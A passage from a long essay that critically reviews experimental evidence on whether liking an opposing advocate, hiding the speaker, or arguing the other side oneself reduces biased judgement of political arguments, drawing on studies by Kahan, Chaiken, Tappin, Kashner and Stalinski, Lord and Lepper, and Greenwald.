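The comparison with unnamed experts is also weaker because the researchers ran the experiment in two waves, in April and August 2007, and everyone who saw named experts was in the second. The researchers randomly assigned those people to experts, so the last three rows of the table can be fairly compared with each other. But people may have heard more about the vaccine by the second wave, which could account for some of the difference between the last three rows and the first two.

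The most important problem for anyone taking Galef's advice is that the swap changed both speakers at once. A hierarchical individualist in the last row heard the case for the vaccine from a man who shared his values and the case against it from a man whose values he rejected. The gap might have closed because he listened to the first man or because he was put off by the second. Galef tells readers only to find a congenial opponent, and most of them will go on hearing their own side from people like themselves.

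Their situation is closer to the fourth row, where both experts are equally close to the reader. The gap there is 0.50, compared with 0.83 when only the reader's own side has a like-minded expert. This reduction is statistically significant, but it is half of what the full swap achieved and leaves the gap close to the 0.57 found with unnamed experts. A like-minded opponent may therefore do little more than undo the harm done by an opponent unlike the reader, in which case an anonymous argument would work about as well. Even this conclusion goes beyond the data, because the affinity score does not distinguish two experts who are both close to the reader from two who are both distant.

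The experiment also does not show that liking or identity was responsible. The experts shared participants' values to varying degrees, but Kahan and colleagues did not ask participants whether they liked the experts. They explain the result by trust, saying that people assume those who share their outlook are more knowledgeable, honest and impartial. They mention threats to identity only in a list of possible mechanisms for later studies to test.

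Kahan and his co-authors also warn against staging such swaps in real debates. Nobody has enough control over public argument to decide who says what, and people who suspect a set-up may conclude that the side behind it has a weak case. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called this the "Orwell effect". Kahan and his co-authors thought something like it had already happened in Texas. In 2007 the state's governor, Rick Perry, a conservative Republican, ordered that schoolgirls get the vaccine, and he looked like the perfect advocate for winning over conservatives. Then it came out that Merck, the vaccine's manufacturer, had donated to his re-election campaign. After an uproar, the legislature overturned the order.

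They recommend instead that people of varied values argue sincerely on both sides. This is the situation in the fourth row, which had the smaller of the two improvements, but they thought it more realistic and more honest. A reader who seeks out a likeable opponent herself has less reason to suspect a set-up, though she could still find, as Texans did, that someone is sponsoring her unexpected ally.

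### What a disliked speaker does

Changing only one speaker is one way to find out which half of the swap matters. Nai (2020), in *The Trump Paradox*, did something close to this with Donald Trump, a speaker the participants already disliked. All 199 participants were students at the University of Amsterdam who had rated him at 30 or below on a 100-point scale of warmth.

The students said how much they would support slowing down their country's economy to limit global warming. Each then read an argument against their own answer. Some answered the question again immediately, while others first saw a made-up tweet in which Trump either agreed or disagreed with the argument.

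The arguments persuaded students on average, but Trump's endorsement made them less persuasive. Among students who had favoured a slowdown, those who saw him endorse the opposing argument changed their minds by 0.95 standard deviations less than those who saw no tweet. Among students who had opposed a slowdown, the difference was 0.50 standard deviations and was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Trump's opposition to an argument did not significantly increase its effect in either group.

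This is some evidence that a disliked ally can make an argument less persuasive, but the groups were small, with between 18 and 42 students in each, and the tweets added new material as well as a new speaker. Students who favoured a slowdown read some reasons to doubt that it would do any good, and were then told that Trump considered climate change an invention of the liberal media. That conspiracy theory might well have put them off even if the tweet had come from someone they had never heard of. This probably helps explain why the effect was larger in this group than in the other, where the tweet was about pollution and China.

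Nai also had no condition with a speaker whom the students liked. If disliking a speaker makes an argument less persuasive, liking one doesn't necessarily make it more persuasive. People could be wary of a few notorious figures and treat everyone else much the same.

### Matching strangers who have things in common

The best test of whether it helps to like the advocate comes from Balietti, Getoor and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing opinion polarization*. Friends usually like each other for reasons unrelated to politics, so they may cope better with political disagreement. But they also tend to agree already, which limits how much they can change each other's minds. The researchers therefore tried to give strangers some of what friends have in common.

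The researchers first collected 158 essays, typically about 270 words long, in which ordinary Americans explained to an imaginary friend why their view of government redistribution of wealth was right. The writers also answered dozens of questions about themselves, such as whether they were perfectionists, what food they liked and whether they sent back bad meals in restaurants. About six months later, a new set of people answered the same questions, and a computer scored how much each person had in common with each writer. Rare similarities counted more, so sharing hazel eyes raised the score more than sharing brown eyes.

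The computer then paired each of the 1,068 new participants with a writer who had a lot or little in common with them, and who agreed or disagreed with them about redistribution. Participants saw a profile listing what they shared with the writer, said how much of a connection they expected to feel, and read the essay. Then they answered the questions about redistribution again and said how close they felt to the writer. The profiles and essays were real.

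This design has two advantages over the vaccine experiment. It varied only one speaker, and the researchers controlled how much that speaker had in common with the reader. Likeability here was based on shared tastes and backgrounds, whereas in the vaccine experiment it was based on shared political values.

The essays moved people slightly towards the writer's view. On a scale from −27 to 27, opponents of redistribution who read an essay in favour moved about 1.3 points towards it, while supporters who read an essay against it moved about 0.4 points away. Even people with strong views became more moderate after reading an essay from the other side. About a quarter of those who read an opposing essay became more extreme, but nobody in the study read an unrelated text, so it is impossible to know how many would have given slightly more extreme answers the second time anyway.

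According to the paper's abstract, feeling close to the writer was associated with an 86% increase in the probability of coming to agree more, which is the result that sounds most favorable to the advice. The figure compares people who said they felt as close as possible to the writer (7 on a seven-point scale) with people who said they felt no closeness at all. Those who felt closest were 19 percentage points more likely to end up nearer the writer's position.

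The researchers did not assign these people to feel close or distant, though, and the 86% relies on closeness measured after they had read the essay. Someone who finds an essay convincing will probably warm to its author, so persuasion could have produced the closeness. The average also includes pairs who were on the same side from the start. The *Supplementary Information for Reducing opinion polarization* gives the average as 82% and notes that the researchers had not planned this analysis. For opponents of redistribution who read an essay in favour, it gives an increase of 58%, from a probability of about 38% to about 61%.

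The researchers did assign how much readers had in common with the writer, which made some writers more appealing than others. The supplement shows that this similarity had no detectable effect on how far readers moved towards the writer's view. Among opponents of redistribution reading an essay in favour, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. Readers had not ignored the profiles, since each standard deviation of similarity clearly raised the connection they expected to feel with the writer, by about half a point on the seven-point scale.

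This does not quite rule out a benefit from liking. The connection that people expected to feel before they read the essay also predicted how far they moved, and the essay can't have caused that expectation. Among opponents of redistribution who read an essay in favour, each extra point of expected connection went with about 0.4 points of extra movement. Some of this may reflect personality, because people who expect to get on with strangers may also be easier to persuade. Even if all of it was due to the connection, a half-point rise in connection would move opinions by only about 0.2 points on a scale from −27 to 27, which is too little for a study of this size to detect reliably. So sharing tastes with an opponent adds little or nothing to the argument's effect.

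Balietti and colleagues reasonably suggest that similarity may not be enough to capture closeness, since we feel close to people for different reasons. Someone who also likes spicy food is very different from a trusted friend, so the study offers little evidence about what an old friend could do. Also, the more a profile resembled the reader, the more likely the reader was to suspect that the researchers had made it up, although the difference was small.

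Balietti and colleagues also found that people felt less close to a writer after reading an opposing essay, and that this drop was much larger than the rise after an essay they agreed with. The drop was greatest among people with strong views, who are the people the advice is most meant to help. This happened even though the essays were civil and readers couldn't reply. If liking an advocate is supposed to keep someone listening, it matters that the first disagreement reduces that liking. An existing friendship might well survive disagreement better than a match a computer had just made.

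### Feeling at one with the speaker

Carpenter and Cruz tested the identity account more directly by measuring whether people felt any kinship with the speaker, which they call "oneness". They asked people how readily they would use "we" for themselves and the speaker. They also had them show how they saw the relationship by choosing from seven pairs of circles, which ranged from barely to almost completely overlapping.

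The topic was a tax on meat to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, which the researchers expected American conservatives to find especially unwelcome. In the first study, 651 people read an argument for the tax from an organisation described as conservative, liberal or bipartisan, and said how likely they were to try to persuade friends and family to support the tax. Matching the organisation to the reader's politics did not have the predicted effect, or even make readers feel more at one with the organisation.

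The second study, with 855 people, used stronger materials and measured attitudes to the tax instead. The speaker was now a conservative radio host, a liberal professor or the head of an agriculture company. Each made much the same case, but the wording changed to suit the speaker.

This time the liberal professor had the predicted effect, though it was small. He persuaded strong Democrats more than the other speakers did, and strong Republicans less. The radio host was the speaker who tested the advice, because he was a conservative bringing conservatives an argument they didn't want to hear. He did not have the predicted effect, and he persuaded Republicans no better than the other speakers did. Republicans even identified with him slightly less than Democrats did. Carpenter and Cruz suggest that a conservative audience may find it hard to identify with anyone who argues for such a policy.

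People judge a speaker partly by the argument, which is a general difficulty for the idea of a likeable advocate. On the identity account, a speaker's identity can make an argument feel safe because people settle that identity before they hear the argument. But a conservative who calls for a meat tax may stop seeming like much of a conservative, just as the writers in Balietti's study seemed less close once readers knew their views.

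People who felt more at one with the speaker changed their attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.36, and Carpenter and Cruz take this as support for their account. However, they measured oneness after people had read the argument, so the correlation raises the same doubt as the 86%. Someone who has just been persuaded to support a meat tax is likely to feel they have more in common with the person who proposed it.

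The evidence was least favorable to the prediction that distinguishes this account from simple trust. The account predicts that people who base more of their identity on their politics will care more about whether the speaker is on their side. In the first study, the speaker's politics instead mattered mainly to people who were less invested in their own. In the second, people's investment in their politics made no clear difference to how the speaker affected their view of the meat tax. Carpenter and Cruz accept that the evidence is inconsistent and suggest that people's investment in the particular issue may be what matters.

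The experiment on online debate by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues also counts against the identity account. Whether the advocate shared the reader's party made no difference to the reader's openness, even on issues where the reader's identity should have been strongly at stake.

### Acknowledging the reader's view

If opposing arguments do feel threatening, a speaker who has nothing in common with the listener might still be able to remove the threat with a two-sided message, which argues for one view while recognising the case for the other. Such a message is nearly the opposite of the vitriolic attacks that hardened people's views in Velez and Liu's experiments.

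In earlier work, the psychologists Mengran Xu and Richard Petty found that two-sided messages had a greater advantage over one-sided ones among people whose views had a stronger moral basis. Emma Young, writing about that work in the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, concluded that people should show that they respect the reasons for the other view while they argue for their own.

Xu and Petty (2024), in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes*, extended the finding to less moralized topics in three studies with 963 people. The more strongly people held a view (for instance, the more certain they were of it), the more a two-sided message outperformed a one-sided one at making them open to the other position. The same was true of views based on political identity. This is encouraging because people with strong views are usually the hardest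 to reach, and because it fits the idea that they feel they have something to defend. But the result concerns openness, which need not lead to fairer judgement.

The explanation for this result matters more to the advice than the result itself. Xu and Petty found that the advantage came from people appreciating that the speaker had acknowledged their view, not from thinking better of the speaker. If that is right, the effect that readers attribute to liking Galef's ideal opponent may come from how that person argues, and a complete stranger can argue the same way.

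Acknowledging an opposing claim before refuting it also has only a small effect. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (2026) compared corrections to health misinformation that did this with corrections that only gave the facts. People were slightly more likely to believe the corrections that acknowledged the claim, whichever source the researchers attributed them to.

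## The case that liking the advocate is a bias of its own

If a likeable advocate changes someone's mind, Galef and Haidt would take this as a sign that the person has finally given the argument a fair hearing. A critic could reply that the person has only traded one irrelevant influence for another. A coffee drinker's wish for coffee to be harmless is not evidence about whether it is, and neither is their fondness for someone who gave it up. If people tend to agree with those they like, someone who seeks out likeable opponents will adopt their mistakes as readily as their insights.

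If liking an advocate opens the mind, it should help good arguments much more than bad ones, because open-minded people can still see that an argument is weak. If liking is simply a reason to agree, it should help bad arguments too, and it should help most when people pay little attention to what the speaker says.

### Two ways of being persuaded

The standard version of the objection comes from the social psychologist Shelly Chaiken. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) distinguished two ways people decide whether to accept a conclusion. In systematic processing, they evaluate the arguments for it. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple, low-effort rule, such as trusting experts. One such rule is that "people generally agree with people they like". Someone who follows it can accept a conclusion without taking in any of the arguments.

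Agreeing with a speaker because you like them saves effort but leads to more mistakes. Chaiken therefore expected people to use this shortcut when little depended on being right, and to read carefully when the topic mattered to them or they expected to have to defend their opinion. On this account, a speaker's likeability should matter mainly to people who don't much care about the question.

But people can read carefully without reading fairly. According to Taber and Lodge, those who care most about an issue work hard to find objections to opposing arguments. The advice to find a likeable opponent is meant for these committed readers, but Chaiken's theory implies that likeability should influence them less than other readers.

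Richard Petty, whose later work found that two-sided messages had an advantage among people with strong views, developed a similar theory with John Cacioppo called the elaboration likelihood model. "Elaboration" means thinking about the merits of an argument. In this theory, the same speaker can affect people in several ways. People who are giving an argument little thought may agree because they like the speaker. Those who are thinking hard may treat a fact about the speaker as an argument, provided it bears on the claim. If the friend who gave up coffee now sleeps well and is in a better mood, that is some evidence about coffee. When people haven't settled how much thought to give a question, the speaker can also influence how much they give it. They might listen more closely to a friend, or assume that the friend has already done the thinking for them.

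Galef's advice depends on likeable speakers making people think more, or think more fairly. But thinking more does not always favour the speaker. Chaiken cites a 1979 experiment in which Petty and Cacioppo found that making an issue matter more to people increased the effect of strong arguments and reduced the effect of weak ones. So if a likeable advocate makes people think harder, they should be less persuaded when the advocate's arguments are weak. If good and bad arguments persuade them equally well, they are probably using the advocate's likeability as a cue.

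### Chaiken's experiments

Chaiken tested the theory on 207 students at the University of Massachusetts and analysed results from 183. The students believed they were taking part in a two-session study of opinions and group discussion. Each read an interview transcript in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch from two semesters to three terms. Other students had disagreed moderately with both proposals and rated the topics as neither important nor unimportant.

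Before giving his arguments, the administrator answered a question about whether he liked working with undergraduates. In the likeable version, he said he really enjoyed it, students were responsible and mature, and the public underestimated them. In the unlikeable version, he said he didn't enjoy it very much, students were irresponsible and immature, and people gave them too much credit. He then gave either six arguments or two of those six, drawn at random.

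To vary how much the topic mattered to the students, Chaiken told some that they would discuss it at the second session and the others that they would discuss something else. There was no second session. About ten days later, an experimenter phoned the students, claimed to be running a campus opinion survey, and asked for their views again.

Students who expected to discuss something else moved 2.59 points towards the administrator's view on a 15-point scale when he was likeable and 1.18 points when he was unlikeable, a statistically significant difference. Among students who expected to discuss the topic, the figures were 2.48 and 1.88, and the difference was not significant. The number of arguments made a significant difference only to students who expected to discuss the topic.

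Ten days later, the opinion shift among students who had cared less and had read the likeable administrator's message had shrunk from 2.59 points to 1.65. Chaiken had predicted this, reasoning that people who adopt a view because of who holds it have few reasons of their own to keep it. The shift did not fade significantly among students who had expected to discuss the topic.

Chaiken's experiment is weaker support for the objection than it looks. Students who weren't thinking much went along with the man who flattered them, and the effect wore off. But the conclusion requires likeability to matter more to these students than to the others, and Chaiken's direct test of that difference was not significant (p = 0.25), nor was the equivalent test for the number of arguments (p = 0.24). A clear effect in one group and an unclear effect in another is weak evidence that the two groups differ, especially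 with only 20 to 26 students in each combination of conditions. There is stronger evidence that the likeable administrator was about one point more persuasive overall, at 2.54 points compared with 1.51.

The results for each combination show a less clear pattern than the averages. In each pair in the table, the first number is the change right after reading and the second is the change ten days later.

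| Students expected to discuss | Likeable, six arguments | Likeable, two arguments | Unlikeable, six arguments | Unlikeable, two arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This topic | 2.79, then 3.02 | 2.20, then 2.48 | 3.28, then 2.15 | 0.48, then 0.94 |
| Another topic | 3.16, then 2.53 | 1.98, then 0.70 | 1.41, then 1.54 | 0.95, then 0.47 |

Likeability may still have influenced students who expected to discuss the topic. When they had six arguments to consider, the unlikeable administrator was initially slightly more persuasive. When they had only two, the likeable one was ahead by 1.7 points. This pattern was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). If it is real, careful readers are swayed more by how much they like the speaker when they have few arguments to consider. That would count against the advice, because liking would help most where the case is weakest, although two arguments don't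 necessarily make a weaker case than six.

The ten-day results fit Chaiken's account poorly. Among the students who had expected to discuss the topic, the likeable administrator's advantage grew from 0.60 points to 1.24, because the students who had read his message moved a little further and the others slipped back. His remaining advantage among the less involved students was only about half as large (0.65 points). Chaiken treats the more involved students' changes as stability, and neither change was statistically significant by itself. But they hardly show that a likeable speaker's influence disappears when people think about the topic.

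It is also unclear whether liking was responsible. The students judged the likeable administrator more expert, more trustworthy, more sincere and less biased, as well as nicer. Students who thought he was more expert tended to change their minds more, but how attractive they found his personality had little relation to how much they changed their minds. Chaiken concedes that it is "probably unwise" to credit the result to liking alone, and that if the less involved students used a shortcut, it was probably about expertise.

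A defender of the advice can also point to the thoughts Chaiken asked the students to list. Those who read the likeable administrator wrote relatively more about his message and less about him. Galef would predict roughly this, since people who aren't preoccupied with resenting the speaker can pay more attention to the argument. But likeability made little difference to how long students spent reading, how many arguments they remembered, or how much they said they had thought about the arguments, so the unlikeable administrator's insult may simply have given students more to write about him.

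The experiment has one advantage over the study of Trump's tweets, because it included a speaker the students liked. On a scale from 1 (most likeable) to 15 (least likeable), Chaiken's students gave the likeable administrator an average rating of 4.22 and the unlikeable one 8.83, which is close to the middle. So the experiment compared a man they liked with one they felt fairly neutral about, despite his low opinion of them. That is close to the choice Galef asks readers to make between a congenial opponent and an ordinary one.

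In her second experiment, Chaiken set liking against the number of arguments. She asked 80 of her students at the University of Toronto to read a speech in favour of three terms. Half got five arguments from an administrator who had disparaged the university and the city, and the others got one argument from an administrator who had praised both. She also told them that the change might come in 1981, when it would affect them, or in 1985, when most of them would have left.

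When the change was far off, the likeable man's single argument moved students 4.68 points and the unlikeable man's five arguments moved them 2.18. When it was near, the likeable man's argument moved them 2.78 points and the unlikeable man's five moved them 3.73, which was not a significant difference. The contrast between the two groups was significant, so this experiment is better evidence than the first that people rely more on the speaker when they have less at stake.

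One weakness of the experiment is that Chaiken told the students it was about forming impressions of a speaker, which could have made them pay more attention to the man than they would have elsewhere. And because the likeable man always gave one argument and the unlikeable man always gave five, we can't tell how much of the change in the result came from liking and how much from the arguments. The students also rated the likeable man as less sincere, perhaps because he gave excessive praise and then offered only one reason.

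### How far this applies to politics

Chaiken's students disagreed with the administrator about term dates, but they had no reason to defend their opinions because the answer didn't threaten their values or their sense of who they were. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, combined the research on how people respond to persuasion when a topic matters to them. They concluded that the response depends on why the topic matters, and distinguished topics that touch people's lasting values from those that affect what they can achieve. Chaiken's students faced the prospect of a group discussion or a new timetable, so we can learn little from the study about topics that touch lasting values. A conservative reading about a meat tax may care a great deal and still not become the sort of careful reader Chaiken had in mind.

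Political scientists have studied something similar in party cues, which tell people where a party or its leader stands on a policy. A leader's endorsement clearly gives people a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the content of the argument. The comparison with a likeable advocate is imperfect, though, because people follow leaders out of loyalty or trust as well as liking.

*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* recounts earlier research in which people, including strong partisans and strong ideologues, followed their party's cue regardless of its ideological direction. Those two groups presumably care a lot about politics, so caring about it does not seem to stop people from relying on the source, though they may not have cared much about the particular policies.

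Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested more directly whether a favoured source stops people from thinking about arguments. As MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes, they surveyed more than 5,000 Donald Trump and Joe Biden voters. The survey covered 24 policies, including the death penalty, foreign aid and tariffs on Chinese goods. On each policy, participants saw their party leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither, and then gave their own view on a seven-point scale.

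Some Trump voters read a paragraph against waterboarding terrorism suspects, which cited a 2014 Senate report as evidence that torture rarely produces reliable intelligence. Others read the same paragraph and also learned that Trump supported waterboarding. If loyalty to Trump replaces thinking about the argument, the paragraph should have had less effect on the second group.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found that learning their leader's position moved people towards the leader, and that reading an argument moved them towards the argument by about the same amount whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed. This held across policies and different kinds of participant. Brailey and Kelly, in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis, got the same results, and found that they held up under several further checks.

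This is evidence against the more alarming version of the objection, in which people who like a source stop listening to anything else. It doesn't rule out a milder version, in which liking a source shifts people towards its view by a fixed amount, in addition to any effect of the arguments. That shift would occur whether the arguments were good or bad, and it would still be a bias if the source's view is no guide to the truth.

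MIT Sloan goes further, saying that leaders influence people because their positions contain useful information, not because of blind loyalty. The experiment does not establish this, because a voter who moves towards Trump out of pure loyalty, then back a little because of the Senate report, would produce the same result as one who treats Trump's opinion as evidence. Participants also saw only the leader's bare position, whereas in ordinary life it comes with talking points from friendly media. The title of *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) adds a qualification that suits Galef, since she aims to take the hostility out of the encounter.

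There is also some evidence on how much regard for a source increases agreement. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on attitudes to cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, an idea few people have firm views about. Republicans trusted a Republican messenger about one point more than a Democratic one on a scale from 0 to 10, but supported the idea only 0.37 points more. Democrats trusted a messenger from their own party 1.26 points more and supported the idea 0.41 points more. So people can trust a speaker a good deal more but agree only slightly more, which limits both the good and the harm that a likeable advocate could do.

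Chaiken's theory suggests thinking harder as a defence. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested this in two large experiments on party cues. People relied less on the cue when they were given information about the policy, but not when they were led to think with more effort. This counts against the idea that people follow sources they favour because they are too lazy to think. It suggests instead that people use whatever information they have and rely on the source when they have nothing better.

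People who are about to meet a charming opponent can probably protect themselves better against this bias by reading up on the subject than by resolving to be on guard.

### When liking a source is reasonable

Some of the traits on Galef's list are also signs of reliability, so the objection goes too far in assuming that a speaker's appeal is irrelevant to whether the speaker is right. Chaiken's students rated the pleasant administrator as more expert and less biased, so they seem to have treated mere friendliness as a sign of reliability. They had little reason to, since his kind remarks about undergraduates were no evidence of what he knew about sleep.

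A friend is different because you usually know something about her record. If she has changed her mind when she turned out to be wrong, and doesn't exaggerate, then her disagreement with you is evidence that you have missed something. A careful person is more likely to hold a view if it is true than if it is false, while a careless person may be about equally likely to hold it either way. It is therefore reasonable to listen more to a careful friend, even if you also like her, but it would be a mistake to give the same weight to someone who is merely good company.

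Galef suggests imagining that a respected friend has made the argument. This may remove a bias in a reader who is angry at the real speaker, but it could introduce one in a reader who has no feelings about the speaker, because respect for the friend could make the argument seem more credible than it is. A fairer exercise would be to imagine the argument coming from the friend and then from someone irritating. If it seems good only when the friend makes it, the reader's respect for the friend is probably the reason.

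### Meeting the arguments before learning who holds them

If both dislike and liking distort judgement, another remedy is not to mention the speaker until the reader has judged the arguments. Kashner and Stalinski (2024), in *Preempting polarization*, tested this on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally and can't charge websites for faster delivery. They chose this issue because the parties' politicians disagreed sharply about it, while most voters had barely heard of it and tended to support net neutrality once someone had explained it.

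The researchers recruited 851 Republicans online and showed them two sets of material. One was a slide show on the politics of net neutrality, which made clear that Democrats supported it and Republicans opposed it. To provoke people, the researchers included pictures of Trump, Obama and Nancy Pelosi, and of protesters chosen to evoke the conservative caricature of a Democrat. The other set was video clips from the BBC and PragerU, a conservative media organisation, with arguments for and against the policy. The researchers removed every sign of where the clips came from. After watching, participants had to write at least 20 words about which argument had convinced them, with a bonus for the best answers on either side.

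Participants saw both sets in random order. At the end, they could split a 50-cent bonus between themselves and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a charity that campaigns for net neutrality.

Republicans who saw the arguments first gave away 21.6% of the bonus, compared with 14.7% for those who saw the parties' positions first. That is about 46% more, or 0.23 standard deviations, though the difference was three and a half cents. The order had a clearer effect on how they judged the arguments. After watching the same clips, 58% of those who did not yet know where the parties stood found an argument for net neutrality more convincing, compared with 42% of those who did.

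About a month later, the researchers invited participants to what looked like an unrelated survey about technology. Those who had seen the arguments first were still about 4 points more supportive of net neutrality on a 100-point scale. The difference was marginally significant (p = 0.085), but there was no sign of a difference on two other policies that the first study had not mentioned. So participants had probably not reported slightly more support just to look consistent to the researchers.

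Kashner and Stalinski then ran the same experiment with 841 Democrats, and the order made no detectable difference to their donations (a gap of 1.5 percentage points, p = 0.585). Knowing their party's position did make Democrats more likely to pick an argument for net neutrality, 85% compared with 77%. The researchers suggest that Democrats already supported the policy so widely that the cue could have little effect. Another possibility is that people feel less need to give to a cause when they know their party will fight for it. Under either explanation, the remedy has worked on donations in only one of the two groups they tried it on.

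The larger donations are also hard to treat as a sign of better reasoning. By the end, everyone had the same information, so a perfectly rational person would have given the same amount whichever order it came in. The experiment suggests that the order swayed some people, but it doesn't show which group ended up with the fairer view. Those who saw the arguments first may have judged them on their merits and kept to that judgement. Or they may have wanted to stick to an opinion because they had written it down, which is also a bias. Kashner and Stalinski say their design can't separate these explanations.

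Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, ran a larger test based on the same principle that order shouldn't matter to a rational person. They asked 1,500 Democrats and Republicans about six real ballot proposals, including one to bring ranked-choice voting to Colorado. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show a participant two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read a short statement for or against the proposal, either before or after they saw the endorsements.

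An endorsement from the participant's own party rather than the other party raised support by about 12 points out of 100, while reading a reason in favour rather than a reason against raised it by about 5. People also rated reasons as more persuasive when these agreed with what their own side had said. This resembles the bias that the objection describes, although the endorsement had no more effect when people saw it first than when they saw it last. Its estimated effect was slightly smaller when it came first, and the data rule out an increase of more than about one point.

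Little and Nunnari conclude that the endorsements did not distort how people took in the reasons. People may have treated their party's view as useful information, as they might a trusted friend's opinion. Like the leaders in Tappin's experiment, the endorsements had their own influence but did not change the effect of the arguments.

The two studies are probably compatible. Kashner and Stalinski used a deliberately inflammatory slide show, while Little and Nunnari listed four politicians. Kashner and Stalinski also made people write down which side had convinced them before half of them knew where their party stood, which gave those people a position of their own to stick to. If the writing made the difference, hiding the speaker's identity would do little by itself.

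In a related experiment, reported in *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto hid a study's result instead of the speaker. Some partisans rated the study's quality before learning whether its result suited their politics. Compared with them, people who already knew the result gave biased ratings. Judging evidence before knowing the result therefore seems to prevent some bias, and readers can sometimes do this, for instance by reading a paper's methods before its findings.

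Removing the speaker has had mixed results outside these experiments. *Endorsements vs. information* describes a series of studies on messages about Covid-19 vaccines and masks. Partisan endorsers often made people less willing to get vaccinated, and endorsements from Trump pushed Democrats and Republicans apart. Nonpartisan information often helped and rarely polarised people. But in the HPV experiment, arguments from unnamed experts widened the gap between people with different values.

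The remedy of hiding the speaker is also hard to apply to most of the questions people argue about. Kashner and Stalinski point out that it suits issues on which people don't yet have firm views. But people already know who tends to make each argument about abortion or gun control. When the speaker is hidden, readers also lose whatever they could have learned from the speaker's record.

Little and Nunnari did find an effect of order in a second experiment with another 1,500 people. They left out the parties and told participants they would have to write an argument for or against a proposal, with the side assigned at random. When participants learned their side after reading the information, being assigned to argue for the proposal made them about 7 points more supportive of it than being assigned to argue against it. When they learned their side before reading, the difference was nearly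 12 points. Participants took in the same material differently once they had a case to make, even though no party or likeable speaker had given them a reason to prefer that side.

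## The case for writing the opposing argument oneself

The effect Little and Nunnari found in their second experiment usually makes bias worse, because most people who argue about politics are arguing for what they already believe. Defenders of steelmanning hope to use the same tendency to reduce bias. If having a case to make leads people to read in its favour, then someone who tries to make the best case for the other side should give that side's arguments a better hearing than usual. She also doesn't need to find a likeable opponent, because she makes the argument herself.

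Psychologists call it self-persuasion when people think up arguments for a position and move towards it as a result. *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of posters against drinking, lists some advantages of self-persuasion over hearing someone else's arguments. People are less likely to notice and correct for the influence of ideas they came up with themselves. They don't feel that anyone is restricting their freedom to decide, so they have no urge to resist. They also tend to pick the reasons they find most compelling. A coffee drinker who has to write the case against coffee will probably leave out the health scare she has already dismissed and write about how badly she slept last week.

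Because people are less wary of their own ideas, they should be easier to persuade with a bad argument of their own as well as a good one. Critics make the same complaint about likeable advocates.

Defenders also say that steelmanning shows people what is wrong with their own position. Someone who writes down the best objection to her view may find that she can't answer it. People seldom do this without prompting. Perkins (2019) ran twelve experiments on how students reason about social and political issues, and found that they neglected the opposing side more than anything else. A short high-school course he designed had a particularly large effect on how much attention students paid to that side.

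### Considering the opposite

Charles Lord and Mark Lepper, who ran the 1979 capital punishment study with Lee Ross, later tested a remedy for the bias they had found. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They credit Francis Bacon with noticing this first.

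The two experiments had 150 participants in all. One measured biased assimilation, using new evidence on a social issue. The other measured how people test an impression of someone's personality, where the usual mistake is to look only for confirmation. For example, someone who has heard that a stranger is outgoing might ask what she likes about parties but not whether she ever prefers to be alone.

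The researchers got people to consider the opposite in two ways, by telling them to do so and by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In *Creating Convergence*, a paper on legal disputes, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) describe the result more strongly, saying that considering the opposite eliminated both biases.

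The comparison helps to rule out that participants were just trying to please the researchers. If they had been, an instruction to be unbiased should have worked better, because it makes very clear what the researchers want. The result also fits Kunda's "illusion of objectivity", since people who already think they are being fair see nothing to change.

Similar exercises have worked on other biases. Babcock and her co-authors describe experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. People showed less of it when they had to explain how things could have turned out differently. In other experiments, people became less overconfident about their predictions after listing arguments against them. Warning people about a bias, or telling them to try harder, generally did not reduce it.

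But considering that the opposite might be true is much less demanding than building the best case for it, and is closer to Galef's selective skeptic test. These experiments are therefore good evidence for a quick mental check, but only indirect evidence for writing a steelman.

### Preparing to argue the other side

The most direct evidence that taking the other side can make people fairer comes from *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969). Several earlier experiments had found that people who present arguments for a position are more likely to accept them than people who only hear them, and that the change lasts longer. To explain this, Greenwald proposed that agreeing to argue for a view changes how people judge the arguments they come across.

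He asked students at Ohio State University whether a college education should be general or specialised for a particular career. He then told them they would write short essays supporting one position, which he had picked for them arbitrarily. Before writing, they had 15 minutes to judge some one-sentence arguments. One argument for general education was that students who take a variety of courses can better decide what suits them. One for specialised education was that colleges must start early to prepare the average student for the highly specialised jobs of the future.

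In the main experiment, 50 students judged ten arguments, five for each side. Greenwald told them to judge each one on its merits, whichever side they were going to argue, and to call it valid if people should take it into account in forming an intelligent opinion. In effect, a student gained a point each time she called an argument for her own side valid or one for the other side invalid, and lost a point each time she did the reverse. A student who favoured her own side in seven of the ten judgments would score 4, and one who split them evenly would score 0. Greenwald later gave the same task to 48 students who were not expecting to write anything.

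The table shows how far each group leaned towards its own view, on a scale from −10 to 10.

| What students expected to do | Favoured general education | Favoured specialised education |
|---|---|---|
| Defend their own view | 3.87 | 4.08 |
| Write nothing | 3.44 | 2.00 |
| Argue for the other view | 0.00 | 1.70 |

Students who expected to defend their own view favoured it in about seven judgments out of ten. Those who expected to argue for the other view accepted nearly equal numbers of arguments from both sides. Students with nothing to write also leaned towards their own view, so the even split seems to differ from how people normally judge arguments.

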